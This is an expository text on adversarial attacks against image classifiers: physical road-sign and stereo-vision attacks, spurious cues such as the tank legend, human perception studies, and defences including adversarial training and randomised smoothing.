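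An attacker who cannot alter a digital image may still be able to put a sticker in front of the camera. The sticker is visible, but it can affect a linear classifier's score as much as an invisible change to the whole picture. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 0.01‖w‖₁. A sticker covering 2% of the picture can move each covered pixel by about 0.5 on average in that direction, which also shifts the score by about 0.01‖w‖₁ if the weights are similar in size.

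Road signs are the best-known target. In 2017, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier they had trained classified it as a speed-limit sign. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee used black tape to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and the camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85 mph. The first test shows that the attack can work in real lighting and from different angles, but only the second shows a fault in a system that drivers were using.

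Visible patterns can also mislead systems that do not classify. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on stereo vision, which estimates distance from two side-by-side cameras. Sara Rampazzi's team found that stripes and other repeated patterns made objects appear nearer or farther than they were. When the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, part of the car seemed close enough to trigger braking.

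A stereo vision system can misjudge the distance to a repeating pattern. It calculates the distance to a point by multiplying the focal length by the gap between the cameras, then dividing by how far the point shifts between the two images. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a point 20 metres away shifts by 25 pixels. If the point lies on a pattern that repeats every 5 pixels, a shift of 30 pixels matches just as well, and the system may report a distance of 16.7 metres.

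Rampazzi's team found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They tested in simulation and with a real vehicle at the university's controlled test site, so the results do not measure how often cars on public roads make this mistake. Rampazzi points out that it can happen without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects can produce the same pattern. The school weapons alert over a bag of crisps also involved no attacker, and it came from a commercial system in daily use.

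### The tank detector that learned the weather

In a popular story, an army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did perfectly on the photographs the researchers had held back for testing, then failed on a new set. Someone finally noticed that all the pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and all those without came from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

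The story is plausible because the network could have relied on a slight difference in overall brightness, just as the linear classifier sorted line images by their total brightness. Testing the network on held-back photographs from the same two days would not have revealed this.

Nobody has found evidence that the tank story is true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many published versions, which differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the decade ranges from the 1960s to the 1990s. In most versions the network detects the weather instead of the tanks, but in others it detects the time of day or the way a laboratory developed the film. The versions also differ on whether the tanks appear in the sunny pictures or the cloudy ones. One person remembers hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984.

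Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI research, published an influential version of the tank story in 1992. They called it a "legend" and gave no source, as Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks*. Hubert Dreyfus told it again in a book the same year, without the word "legend".

Laveen Kanal recalled in 1991 that his group at Philco-Ford had worked in 1962 and 1963 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, using layers of threshold units. Kanal and Randall published the method in *Recognition system design by statistical analysis* (1964). By Kanal's account, it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. The group had also considered brightness. A 1962 project report describes a step that compares each point with its surroundings, which removes any overall difference in brightness between pictures.

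The other account comes from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, who wrote in 2013 that the story began with him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. He suggested there that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not claim that anyone had checked.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* proposes that the talk was about the Philco-Ford work and that Fredkin's question came to be told as fact as people repeated the story. The dates fit, but no record confirms that the talk described that project. The army kept the final reports secret, so outsiders could not easily correct the story. The failure most likely never took place.

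Similar failures are well documented. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed differently on different days, and the classifier used the bubbles and ignored the insects. Dietterich's team found this by mapping which parts of each picture affected the answer. Photographing the insects in random order would have prevented the problem. In a competition to identify fish, an entrant's network did well at first by using the boats in the pictures, because particular boats caught particular fish, but it failed on the competition's own validation photographs.

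In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a network badly, so that it told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice. The example is often repeated as if the flaw were accidental.

Classifiers usually lose only some of their accuracy on photographs from a new collection. In 2011, Torralba and Efros tested support vector machines across several collections. One classifier recognised cars with 57% accuracy in the collection it was trained on and 36% in another. In a later comparison, a support vector machine recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs. A convolutional network trained on the same collection relied on the horses themselves, although it may have recognised aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them.

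## How people respond to the images that fool classifiers

People can easily tell when a classifier has mislabelled a dog as an ostrich, but the alteration that fooled it may also affect their judgement. In experiments, people are sensitive to some of the same alterations as classifiers, but usually much less so. The main exception is that images made to fool classifiers trained to resist attacks can mislead people too.

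### Altered images seen for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on attacks transferring from networks to people, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement. They attacked ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which people can see but does not normally hide the object.

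In the experiment, 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns that interrupt further visual processing. In some sessions, they pressed one of two buttons to say whether the picture showed a cat or a dog. Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbages. As a control, some pictures had the same kind of change turned upside down before it was added. The flipped change kept its contrast and texture but altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

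People made more mistakes when the change was added the right way up than when it was added upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report the same experiment and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another version, neither answer was correct. People might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three groups of images, so the changes did more than make the images harder to recognise.

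Elsayed and colleagues concluded that these images generally fool people only when time is short. With more time, signals that travel back from later to earlier stages of the visual system may correct the mistake. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that cannot be found using networks without such feedback.

In a later control experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people the cat and dog task with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the upside-down control. The researchers suggest that large changes may hide some of the details that distinguish cats from dogs, which could explain part of the original effect.

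### Small shifts with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with smaller changes, from 2 to 16 brightness steps, and no time limit. In each, about 390 people saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named object, such as a cat.

| Photograph | The two versions | How far choices moved from 50% towards the attack |
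|---|---|---|
| A cat | One altered to look more like a cat to networks, the other less | 3 to 5 points |
| Something else | One altered towards "cat", the other with the same change mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| Something else | One altered towards "cat", the other towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

The last experiment is the hardest to explain away because people's choices for the same pair of images changed as the question alternated between the two targets. A general preference for the sharper or cleaner version could not produce that pattern.

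The effect is still small. In the last experiment, with changes of 2 brightness steps, people made the choice that the attack favoured in 52% of cases, while a network that had not been used to make the images did so in 85.3%. If the attack determined some choices and the rest were random guesses between the two versions, it determined about 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the network's.

The task was also designed to reveal weak influences. If both versions show the same omelette, even a faint cue can determine which one people choose as "more like a cat". When people had to name what a single altered photograph showed, they made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps. The experiments therefore show that people and networks share some sensitivities, but not that small attacks make people misclassify objects.

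According to Veerabadran and colleagues, subtle statistical patterns in natural images cause the sensitivity that people and classifiers share. Attacks made with convolutional networks and with transformers, which have a very different design, both shifted people's choices. When 396 people compared the two kinds directly, they favoured the transformers' images by 10 to 13 percentage points. The transformers' changes followed the edges of objects more closely, which may be why people responded to them more.

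### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to predict a classifier's mistakes. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. Seven of the eight experiments recruited 200 people each, and the one with 3D objects recruited 400. The pictures stayed on the screen until people answered.

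Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. In the first experiment, which used fooling images, 98% of people did. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often, on average, people agreed with the machine.

| Images | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
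|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images | Machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images | 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| The same, but asking "What is this?" | 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling images like television static | 8 images for each label | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 other digits | 16% | 11% |
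| Photographs with a small patch of noise | Machine's label or a random one | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | Machine's label or a random one | 60% | 50% |

The two measures can give very different impressions. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who matched the machine at least twice counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it once. Someone guessing at random has a 26% chance of two or more matches and a 37% chance of exactly one, so about 45% of random guessers would have counted as agreeing. The reported figures were 88% and 90%, but none of the 335 people in those two experiments matched the machine on even half the images.

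### Why beating chance is not seeing the object

A person can beat chance in a forced choice by ruling out bad answers. Someone asked whether an orange-yellow blob is a bagel or a pinwheel will probably choose "bagel", even if the blob doesn't look like one. That choice shows that "bagel" fits better than "pinwheel", but it doesn't show that the person would pick "bagel" from 1,000 labels, as the classifier did.

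A rough calculation shows that people could agree with the classifier as often as they did without recognising what it recognises. Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 fooling images. If people guessed on those 21, and on the other 27 used colour and shape only to narrow the labels to six, including the classifier's, they would agree with it about 10% of the time when choosing among 48 labels. They would agree 75% of the time when choosing between its label and a random one. The measured figures were 10% and 74%. The real images varied more than this calculation assumes, and a few plainly showed the object, such as a chain-link fence.

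Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the alternatives. For each of ten images, they offered people four labels for things that shared the image's obvious features. An image with a glowing orange curve, which the network called a volcano, came with "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, just above the 25% expected by chance. Another group, who saw the same images with randomly chosen alternatives, chose it 49.8% of the time. The network was more than 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 labels available.

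Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection, so they had people choose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People still favoured the first, so they picked up more than colour. But the network's second choice is not necessarily the label people find hardest to rule out, and Dujmović and colleagues used harder alternatives.

Zhou and Firestone did not claim that people spontaneously see the objects. They pointed out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, a distinction that people can make but a classifier that must pick a label cannot. They also doubted that people could guess the label in the famous example of a network calling a panda a gibbon, since the change is often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. In their view, such cases may reveal more about the limits of eyes and screens than about how people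 recognise objects.

### Attacks that mislead people too

People's apparent resistance to these images depends partly on which network the attacker uses to make them. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared attacks made with ordinary networks to attacks made with robust networks, which had been trained on attacked images. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. The largest changes had a Euclidean length of 30 across 150,528 pixel values, or typically about 20 brightness steps per value.

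Image changes made with ordinary networks barely affected people. The largest changes made with a robust network led people to choose a different category from the original about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so short viewing times do not explain the result. Changes had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as they affected robust networks.

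Such an attack has fooled people if the right answer is still the animal in the original photograph, but if the right answer is the animal people now see, the attack has changed what the picture shows.

### How much robust accuracy to demand

Robustness tests normally keep an image's original label after it is altered, so they can mark a classifier wrong when it agrees with people. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Their best network correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 images it got wrong and rated their confidence in each label as high or low.

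The three people were right on about 64% of these images on average. Assuming they would have been right on every image the network classified correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The attack caused much of the shortfall, since their accuracy on the unaltered versions of the same images was about 25% higher.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some showed no clear object, but for 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network.

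| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human accuracy | 90.46% | 96.46% |

On this test, a target much above 90% would reward a classifier for giving labels that people can no longer see in the pictures. Removing the invalid images is better than lowering the target, because the network still scores 17 percentage points below people on the images that remain.

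The 90% figure is an estimate for one test, not a general limit. It comes from three people who worked on the project, and the attack was designed to fool their network, not them. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a small change can erase much of an object. The network was also robust, the kind that Gaziv and colleagues found most effective for creating attacks against people. An attack on another network would produce different images, and perhaps a different number of invalid ones.

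### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

If attacks on robust classifiers also affect people, such classifiers might divide images into categories much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four leading robust classifiers. Two were convolutional networks and two were transformers, and all were trained to resist changes of up to 4 brightness steps.

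They made the test images as follows.

1. Choose two of the four classifiers and give each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Use an image generator to produce candidate pictures. Score each by how much probability both classifiers give to their own targets.
3. Adjust the generator's inputs towards the better candidates and repeat, for up to 500 rounds.
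4. Do this at least eight times from different starting points and keep the three pictures with the strongest disagreement.

With six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes, this gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them online, so every image received ten judgements. With no time limit, participants chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

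| Predictor of a person's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 50.8% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 49.3% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine people | 85.0 to 86.8% |

The figures for each classifier cover only the images made to set it against another classifier. They stayed near 50% even when all ten people agreed, and when participants said they were certain. The two convolutional networks matched people weakly on a score that took confidence into account, at 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

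The average agreement over the four classifiers must be 50%, however closely they resemble people, because the two classifiers compared on each image predict opposite labels and a person's choice can match only one of them. The experiment could still show whether any one classifier usually agreed with people. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, well above any classifier's score in the actual experiment.

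Other comparisons avoid this constraint. When each of the four classifiers was tested on images designed to make the other three disagree, it agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images. On average, these agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, whereas two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, the more robust classifiers did not agree with people significantly more often.

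These percentages do not measure everyday agreement, because the search looked for pictures on which classifiers disagree. On a sample of ordinary photographs, the four classifiers picked the correct label out of 1,000 between 71% and 80% of the time. The study shows that people classify some images consistently when robust classifiers do not, but it does not measure how often such images turn up in use.

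The result is compatible with that of Gaziv and colleagues because training on attacked images controls a classifier's answers only near the training photographs. The generated images can lie far from any of them, where training does not directly set the boundaries between categories.

### What a human reviewer could catch

How easily a reviewer who sees only the input can notice that it has been altered depends on the attack. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six attacks that ignore the usual limits on how much an image may change and recolour a picture or rework it with an image generator. Their 346 participants rated how modified the images looked. An attack counted as unnoticeable if its images got nearly the same average rating as real ones, and none of the six met this standard. Because the test compares averages, it does not show that a reviewer would spot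 every altered image.

Other attacks are much harder to see. In a test reported in *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered pictures with the originals side by side. They picked out 94.5% of the pictures altered by an older patch attack but only 4.2% of those altered by a new one designed to be inconspicuous. A reviewer without the originals would probably do worse.

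Checking the classifier's answer against the picture is easier, because the reviewer only has to recognise the object. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with semi-transparent geometric patterns that sharply reduced the accuracy of most of the networks they tested. Six people, choosing among ten classes with no time limit, identified more than 93% of the images correctly even with the heaviest patterns. A reviewer like this would catch a dog labelled "ostrich" after an invisible attack, random noise given a confident label, or a bag of crisps reported as a gun. They could also reject the images that Borji reduced to coloured noise, which the classifier still gave their original labels.

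This check fails when the attack changes the evidence that the reviewer relies on. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used image generators to add signs of cancer to healthy mammograms and remove them from cancerous ones. Of the images that a diagnostic network had classified correctly, 69.1% fooled it after the change. Five breast radiologists, who could take as long as they thought reasonable, identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images as fake. Studying 100 example pairs of real and altered images did not reliably help, and two of the five became significantly worse at recognising real mammograms.

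Zhou and colleagues point out that invisible noise may be easier for an expert to catch than a convincing added tumour, because the wrong diagnosis conflicts with what the image shows. When a tumour has been added, the image supports the wrong diagnosis, so the expert would need other evidence, such as the patient's earlier scans.

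## What makes a classifier harder to fool, and at what cost

For a single weighted-threshold unit, a formula gives the most damaging change to any input, so training can minimise the worst-case loss exactly. For a deep network, training has to rely on attacks that may miss the worst change, or on proofs that cover only some kinds of change. Both approaches make networks much harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

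### Training a single unit against the worst case

An attacker with a budget of ε can lower y(w·x + b), the score in favour of the correct label, by at most ε times the dual norm of w. The logistic loss falls as this score rises, so the attack that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. The worst-case loss is therefore

log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*,

and ‖w‖* is the dual norm. If every input can change by up to ε, this norm is the sum of the absolute weights. For the fire alarm, that sum is 5. When there is a fire and the score is 2, a budget of 0.1 per sensor lowers the worst-case score to 1.5 and raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.20.

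Ordinary training can reduce its loss by enlarging the weights without moving the boundary. Training on the worst-case loss removes this weakness. Suppose the budget is 0.6, so the alarm's worst-case score is 2 − 3 = −1. Doubling the weights and the bias lowers the ordinary loss from 0.13 to 0.02 but raises the worst-case loss from 1.31 to 2.13. Larger weights reduce the worst-case loss only on examples that are farther from the boundary than the budget.

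The worst-case loss also discourages reliance on weak cues. If an attacker can change each input feature by ε, a weight wᵢ lets them reduce the margin by ε|wᵢ|, so the weight helps only if its cue is stronger than ε. With 10,000 weak cues of strength 0.03 and ε = 0.06, the best weight for each of them is zero. If those cues carry real information, dropping them makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, a trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved.

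Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, analyse a simple way to minimise the worst-case loss. At each step, the algorithm computes the most damaging change to every training example for the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the altered examples. They prove that, for a convex loss such as logistic loss, the algorithm comes as close as desired to the lowest possible worst-case loss on the training data.

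### Why a penalty on large weights is not the same

Weight decay also discourages large weights, but it adds a multiple of their norm to the loss, whereas adversarial training subtracts it from the score. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the subtracted penalty fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, even under the worst-case perturbation. The slope of the logistic loss at a score of m has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is about 0.007 at a worst-case score of 5. Such an example hardly shrinks the weights, while weight decay keeps shrinking them however wide the margins are.

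Weight decay overestimates the threat even more in networks with many classes, because no single change to the input can align with every class's weights at once. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained maxout networks on handwritten digits against changes of 0.25 per pixel, but even a first-layer weight decay of 0.0025 was too strong and left the training error above 5%. Weaker weight decay allowed training to succeed but did not improve test accuracy.

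A penalty on the weights is exactly the right defense against one kind of attacker. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an attacker with a total budget c to divide among the training examples. The support vector machine's loss for each example is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)).

1. Moving an example by a distance d raises its hinge loss by at most d‖w‖*. However the attacker divides the budget, the total loss therefore rises by at most c‖w‖*.
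2. If no hyperplane separates the classes, every boundary misclassifies at least one example. The hinge loss of that example rises in full proportion to any further damage, so an attacker who spends the whole budget on it raises the total by exactly c‖w‖*.

The worst-case total is therefore the ordinary total plus c‖w‖*, the same sum that a support vector machine with a norm penalty minimises. Support vector machines usually penalise the squared norm instead, but Xu and colleagues note that the two penalties are equivalent once their strength is adjusted.

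This explains why penalising large weights gives some robustness, but too little. A real attacker doesn't have to split one budget across all inputs. If each of 1,000 examples can move by 0.1, their changes can add up to 100. A penalty large enough to cover that total would also count damage to examples that no attack within the budget can put at risk.

The penalty also reflects an assumption about which changes are likely. Xu and colleagues note that rescaling each input by its spread amounts to assuming that inputs that vary more will also be disturbed more. An attacker who can change every pixel equally breaks that assumption, which fits Tanay and Griffin's finding that a classifier trained on rescaled pixels leaned by more than 85°.

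In a related regression problem, training against attacks can lead to the same solution as an ordinary weight penalty. An attack of Euclidean length δ enlarges an error r to |r| + δ‖w‖, and training minimizes the square of this enlarged error. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, shows that for bell-shaped data, this training behaves like ordinary least squares with a weight penalty that adjusts as training proceeds. If the process settles, it reaches the solution that a fixed penalty on the squared weights would give, with the attacks determining the penalty's strength.

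### Finding a robust halfspace

When some flat boundary keeps every training example farther away than the budget, the perceptron rule can find a robust one. It needs only to process the attacked version of each example in place of the original. Suppose the inputs have length at most R, the best margin is γ, and attacks have Euclidean length at most ε. The attacked inputs then have length at most R + ε and a margin of at least γ − ε, so Novikoff's bound becomes

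((R + ε)/(γ − ε))².

With R = 10 and γ = 0.5, the limit is 400 mistakes without attacks, 1,681 with a budget of 0.25, and about 10,800 with a budget of 0.4. Once the classifier completes a full pass without a mistake, no attack within the budget can fool it on any training example.

Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, prove a much more general result for this noiseless case: a robust halfspace is easy to find whenever an attack on a halfspace is easy to compute. Their algorithm picks some weights and looks for a training example that an attack can flip. If it finds one, it uses the altered example to rule out some of the possible weights, then picks again from the rest. The result covers attacks that shift or rotate an image as well as those that make changes of limited size. For the usual norms, learning a robust halfspace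 takes about as many examples as learning an ordinary one.

Noisy labels make the task harder, to a degree that depends on the noise. Montasser and colleagues still have an efficient algorithm for every standard norm if each label is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the input. Under the hinge loss, wrongly labelled examples far from the boundary would strongly influence its position. The algorithm instead uses a loss that keeps falling slightly for correct answers beyond the margin, so that far from the boundary the influence of wrong labels almost cancels that of correct ones.

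If an adversary can choose which labels are wrong, finding the best robust halfspace is computationally intractable in general. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, therefore accept an error slightly above the best possible, against a slightly smaller perturbation budget. Their algorithm feeds randomly chosen misclassified examples to a perceptron-like learner. It restarts many times because a run succeeds only if about 1/γ² random choices all avoid the wrong labels, where γ is the budget and the inputs have size at most 1.

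The running time therefore grows exponentially with 1/γ² for the Euclidean norm and like d^(1/γ²) for the maximum norm, where d is the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, γ = 0.1 gives factors of 2¹⁰⁰ and d¹⁰⁰. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method that outputs a halfspace can do much better in the maximum norm.

These bounds cover the worst possible data. For well-behaved data, including data with a bell-shaped distribution, Zou and colleagues prove that ordinary adversarial training works even when some labels are arbitrarily wrong. If the best halfspace has a robust error of 1% against Euclidean attacks, training with the logistic loss guarantees an error on the order of √0.01, or 10%. An S-shaped loss, which limits the influence of any one example, guarantees an error on the order of 1%. For attacks measured in the maximum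 norm, the guarantees are weaker and get worse as the number of input features grows.

### Units that ignore small changes

Even the best halfspace may have a boundary that passes close to most of the data. Its score has the same slope everywhere, so it can be flat near one training example only if all the weights are zero, and then every input gets the same answer. A network's score can slope between examples and be flat near them, because the outputs of its hidden units can stay constant when the input changes slightly. Most of the hidden units behave this way in the robust network that Vardi and colleagues constructed.

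Radial basis units achieve something similar by responding only near a stored template. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network of these units on digits altered by a one-step attack, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. The network misclassified 55.4% of them, compared with 99.9% for softmax regression. Its average confidence was only 1.2% on those mistakes, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits, so a system that rejected low-confidence answers would have caught most of them. One-step attacks are not the strongest against a curved function, though, so a stronger attack could fool the network more often.

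The same property makes radial basis units poor at generalising. A 7 shifted a few pixels sideways is still a 7, but it may be far from every stored 7 when distance is measured pixel by pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with similar units, and every version that resisted attacks had a high error even on its training data.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced only the final weighted sums of an image network with distances to the average features of each class. The network became much more robust to small attacks, even without adversarial training, but worse at telling classes apart. Wang attributes both effects to the lower sensitivity of distances. However, choosing the class with the nearest average also produces flat boundaries between classes, as weighted sums do, so the shape of the boundaries cannot fully explain the results. The features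 the network learns and the position of the boundaries must matter too.

Modelling the inputs as well as the labels does not give the same protection. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network that learns what digits look like. It misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of digits altered to fool it.

### Adversarial training of deep networks

Adversarial training applies the worst-case approach to a whole network. No formula gives the most damaging change to an input, so the procedure searches for it, usually with projected gradient descent.

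1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. For each one, run this search to find a damaging change within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the altered inputs, using the original labels.
4. Change the network's weights to reduce that loss.
5. Attack the next batch using the new weights, because the old attacks soon go out of date.

The search adds a lot of computation to training. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven passes through the network and back, compared with one in ordinary training.

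In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mix of ordinary digits and digits altered by a one-step attack. This cut its error rate on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The error rate under attack was 86.2% when each pixel in training moved up or down by exactly 0.25, and 90.4% when it moved by a random amount up to 0.25. Random changes mostly cancel in a weighted sum, so few of them are damaging.

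The network also needed more capacity, so Goodfellow and colleagues increased each layer from 240 units to 1,600. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had a 1.14% error rate on ordinary digits. In this case, adversarial training also improved accuracy on ordinary digits, lowering the average error rate to 0.78%.

Applying the attacks to a hidden layer instead of the input worked less well. Because ReLU-like units have no upper limit, a network can make its hidden activity so large that a change of fixed size hardly matters. This reduces the training loss without making the network more robust to changes in the input.

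### What robustness costs in accuracy

Adversarial training usually reduces a photograph classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs, called clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026) measured this loss in *VanillaBench* for all 186 models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Robust accuracy in this ranking is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Test and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Mean gap to the same design, trained ordinarily |
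|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness steps per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 brightness steps per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4 brightness steps per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The gaps are differences in clean accuracy. The last column is the fairer comparison, but it covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same design. Even these figures don't isolate the effect of the attacks, because the two versions of a design may also differ in training data and other settings. The ImageNet comparison uses older training recipes for the ordinary models, so the gap may be larger with newer ones.

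The most robust model for CIFAR-10 under the limit of 8 steps has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, the latter below the roughly 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered photographs, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. On ImageNet, the most robust model reaches 78.8% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. The models in the ranking date from 2024 or earlier.

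Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model fails on every attacked photograph and all mistakes are equally harmful, the most robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7% of the photographs are attacked. If a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake, the robust model is worth using even when attacks are much rarer.

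Combining classifiers can narrow the gap between robust and ordinary models. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest gap to the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model under the 8-step limit, at 4.27 points.

### Randomised smoothing

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack measures only how often those particular attacks fail. A certificate proves that no change up to a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. For a single unit, the distance from the input to the decision boundary already provides a certificate. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a tight guarantee.

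Smoothing turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one. It adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input and runs the base classifier on many noisy copies. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that the copies receive most often. If a fraction p of all possible noisy copies gets that label, and p is more than half, no change shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

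can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a bell curve has probability p. With σ = 0.25, the radius R is 0.32 when p is 90%, 0.58 when p is 99% and 0.77 when p is 99.9%.

The derivation asks which base classifier would be the easiest to fool, given only p.

1. An attacker who changes x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The cloud keeps its shape.
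2. The move makes some noisy inputs more likely and others less likely. The ratio of the new likelihood to the old grows steadily in the direction of δ and stays the same at right angles to it.
3. The worst base classifier gives the original label where this ratio is lowest and another label where it is highest. It therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so a halfspace is again the extreme case.
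4. For a fraction p of the original copies to fall on the correct side, this boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the attack, it lies σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ away.
5. More than half the copies keep the original label as long as this remaining distance is positive, that is, as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Since the worst case is itself a possible base classifier, no larger radius can follow from p alone.

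Smoothing does not make a single weighted-threshold unit harder to fool. Noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so the majority of noisy copies always get the original answer. With σ = 0.5, about 91% of noisy copies of the fire alarm's readings still set it off. The formula then gives a radius of 0.67, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. A network can benefit because its boundary is irregular. An attacker can find a narrow region of errors near an input, but too few noisy copies land in it to change the majority answer.

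The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97, while the certified radius is usually below 1. An ordinary network would fail on pictures this noisy, so the base network has to train on them.

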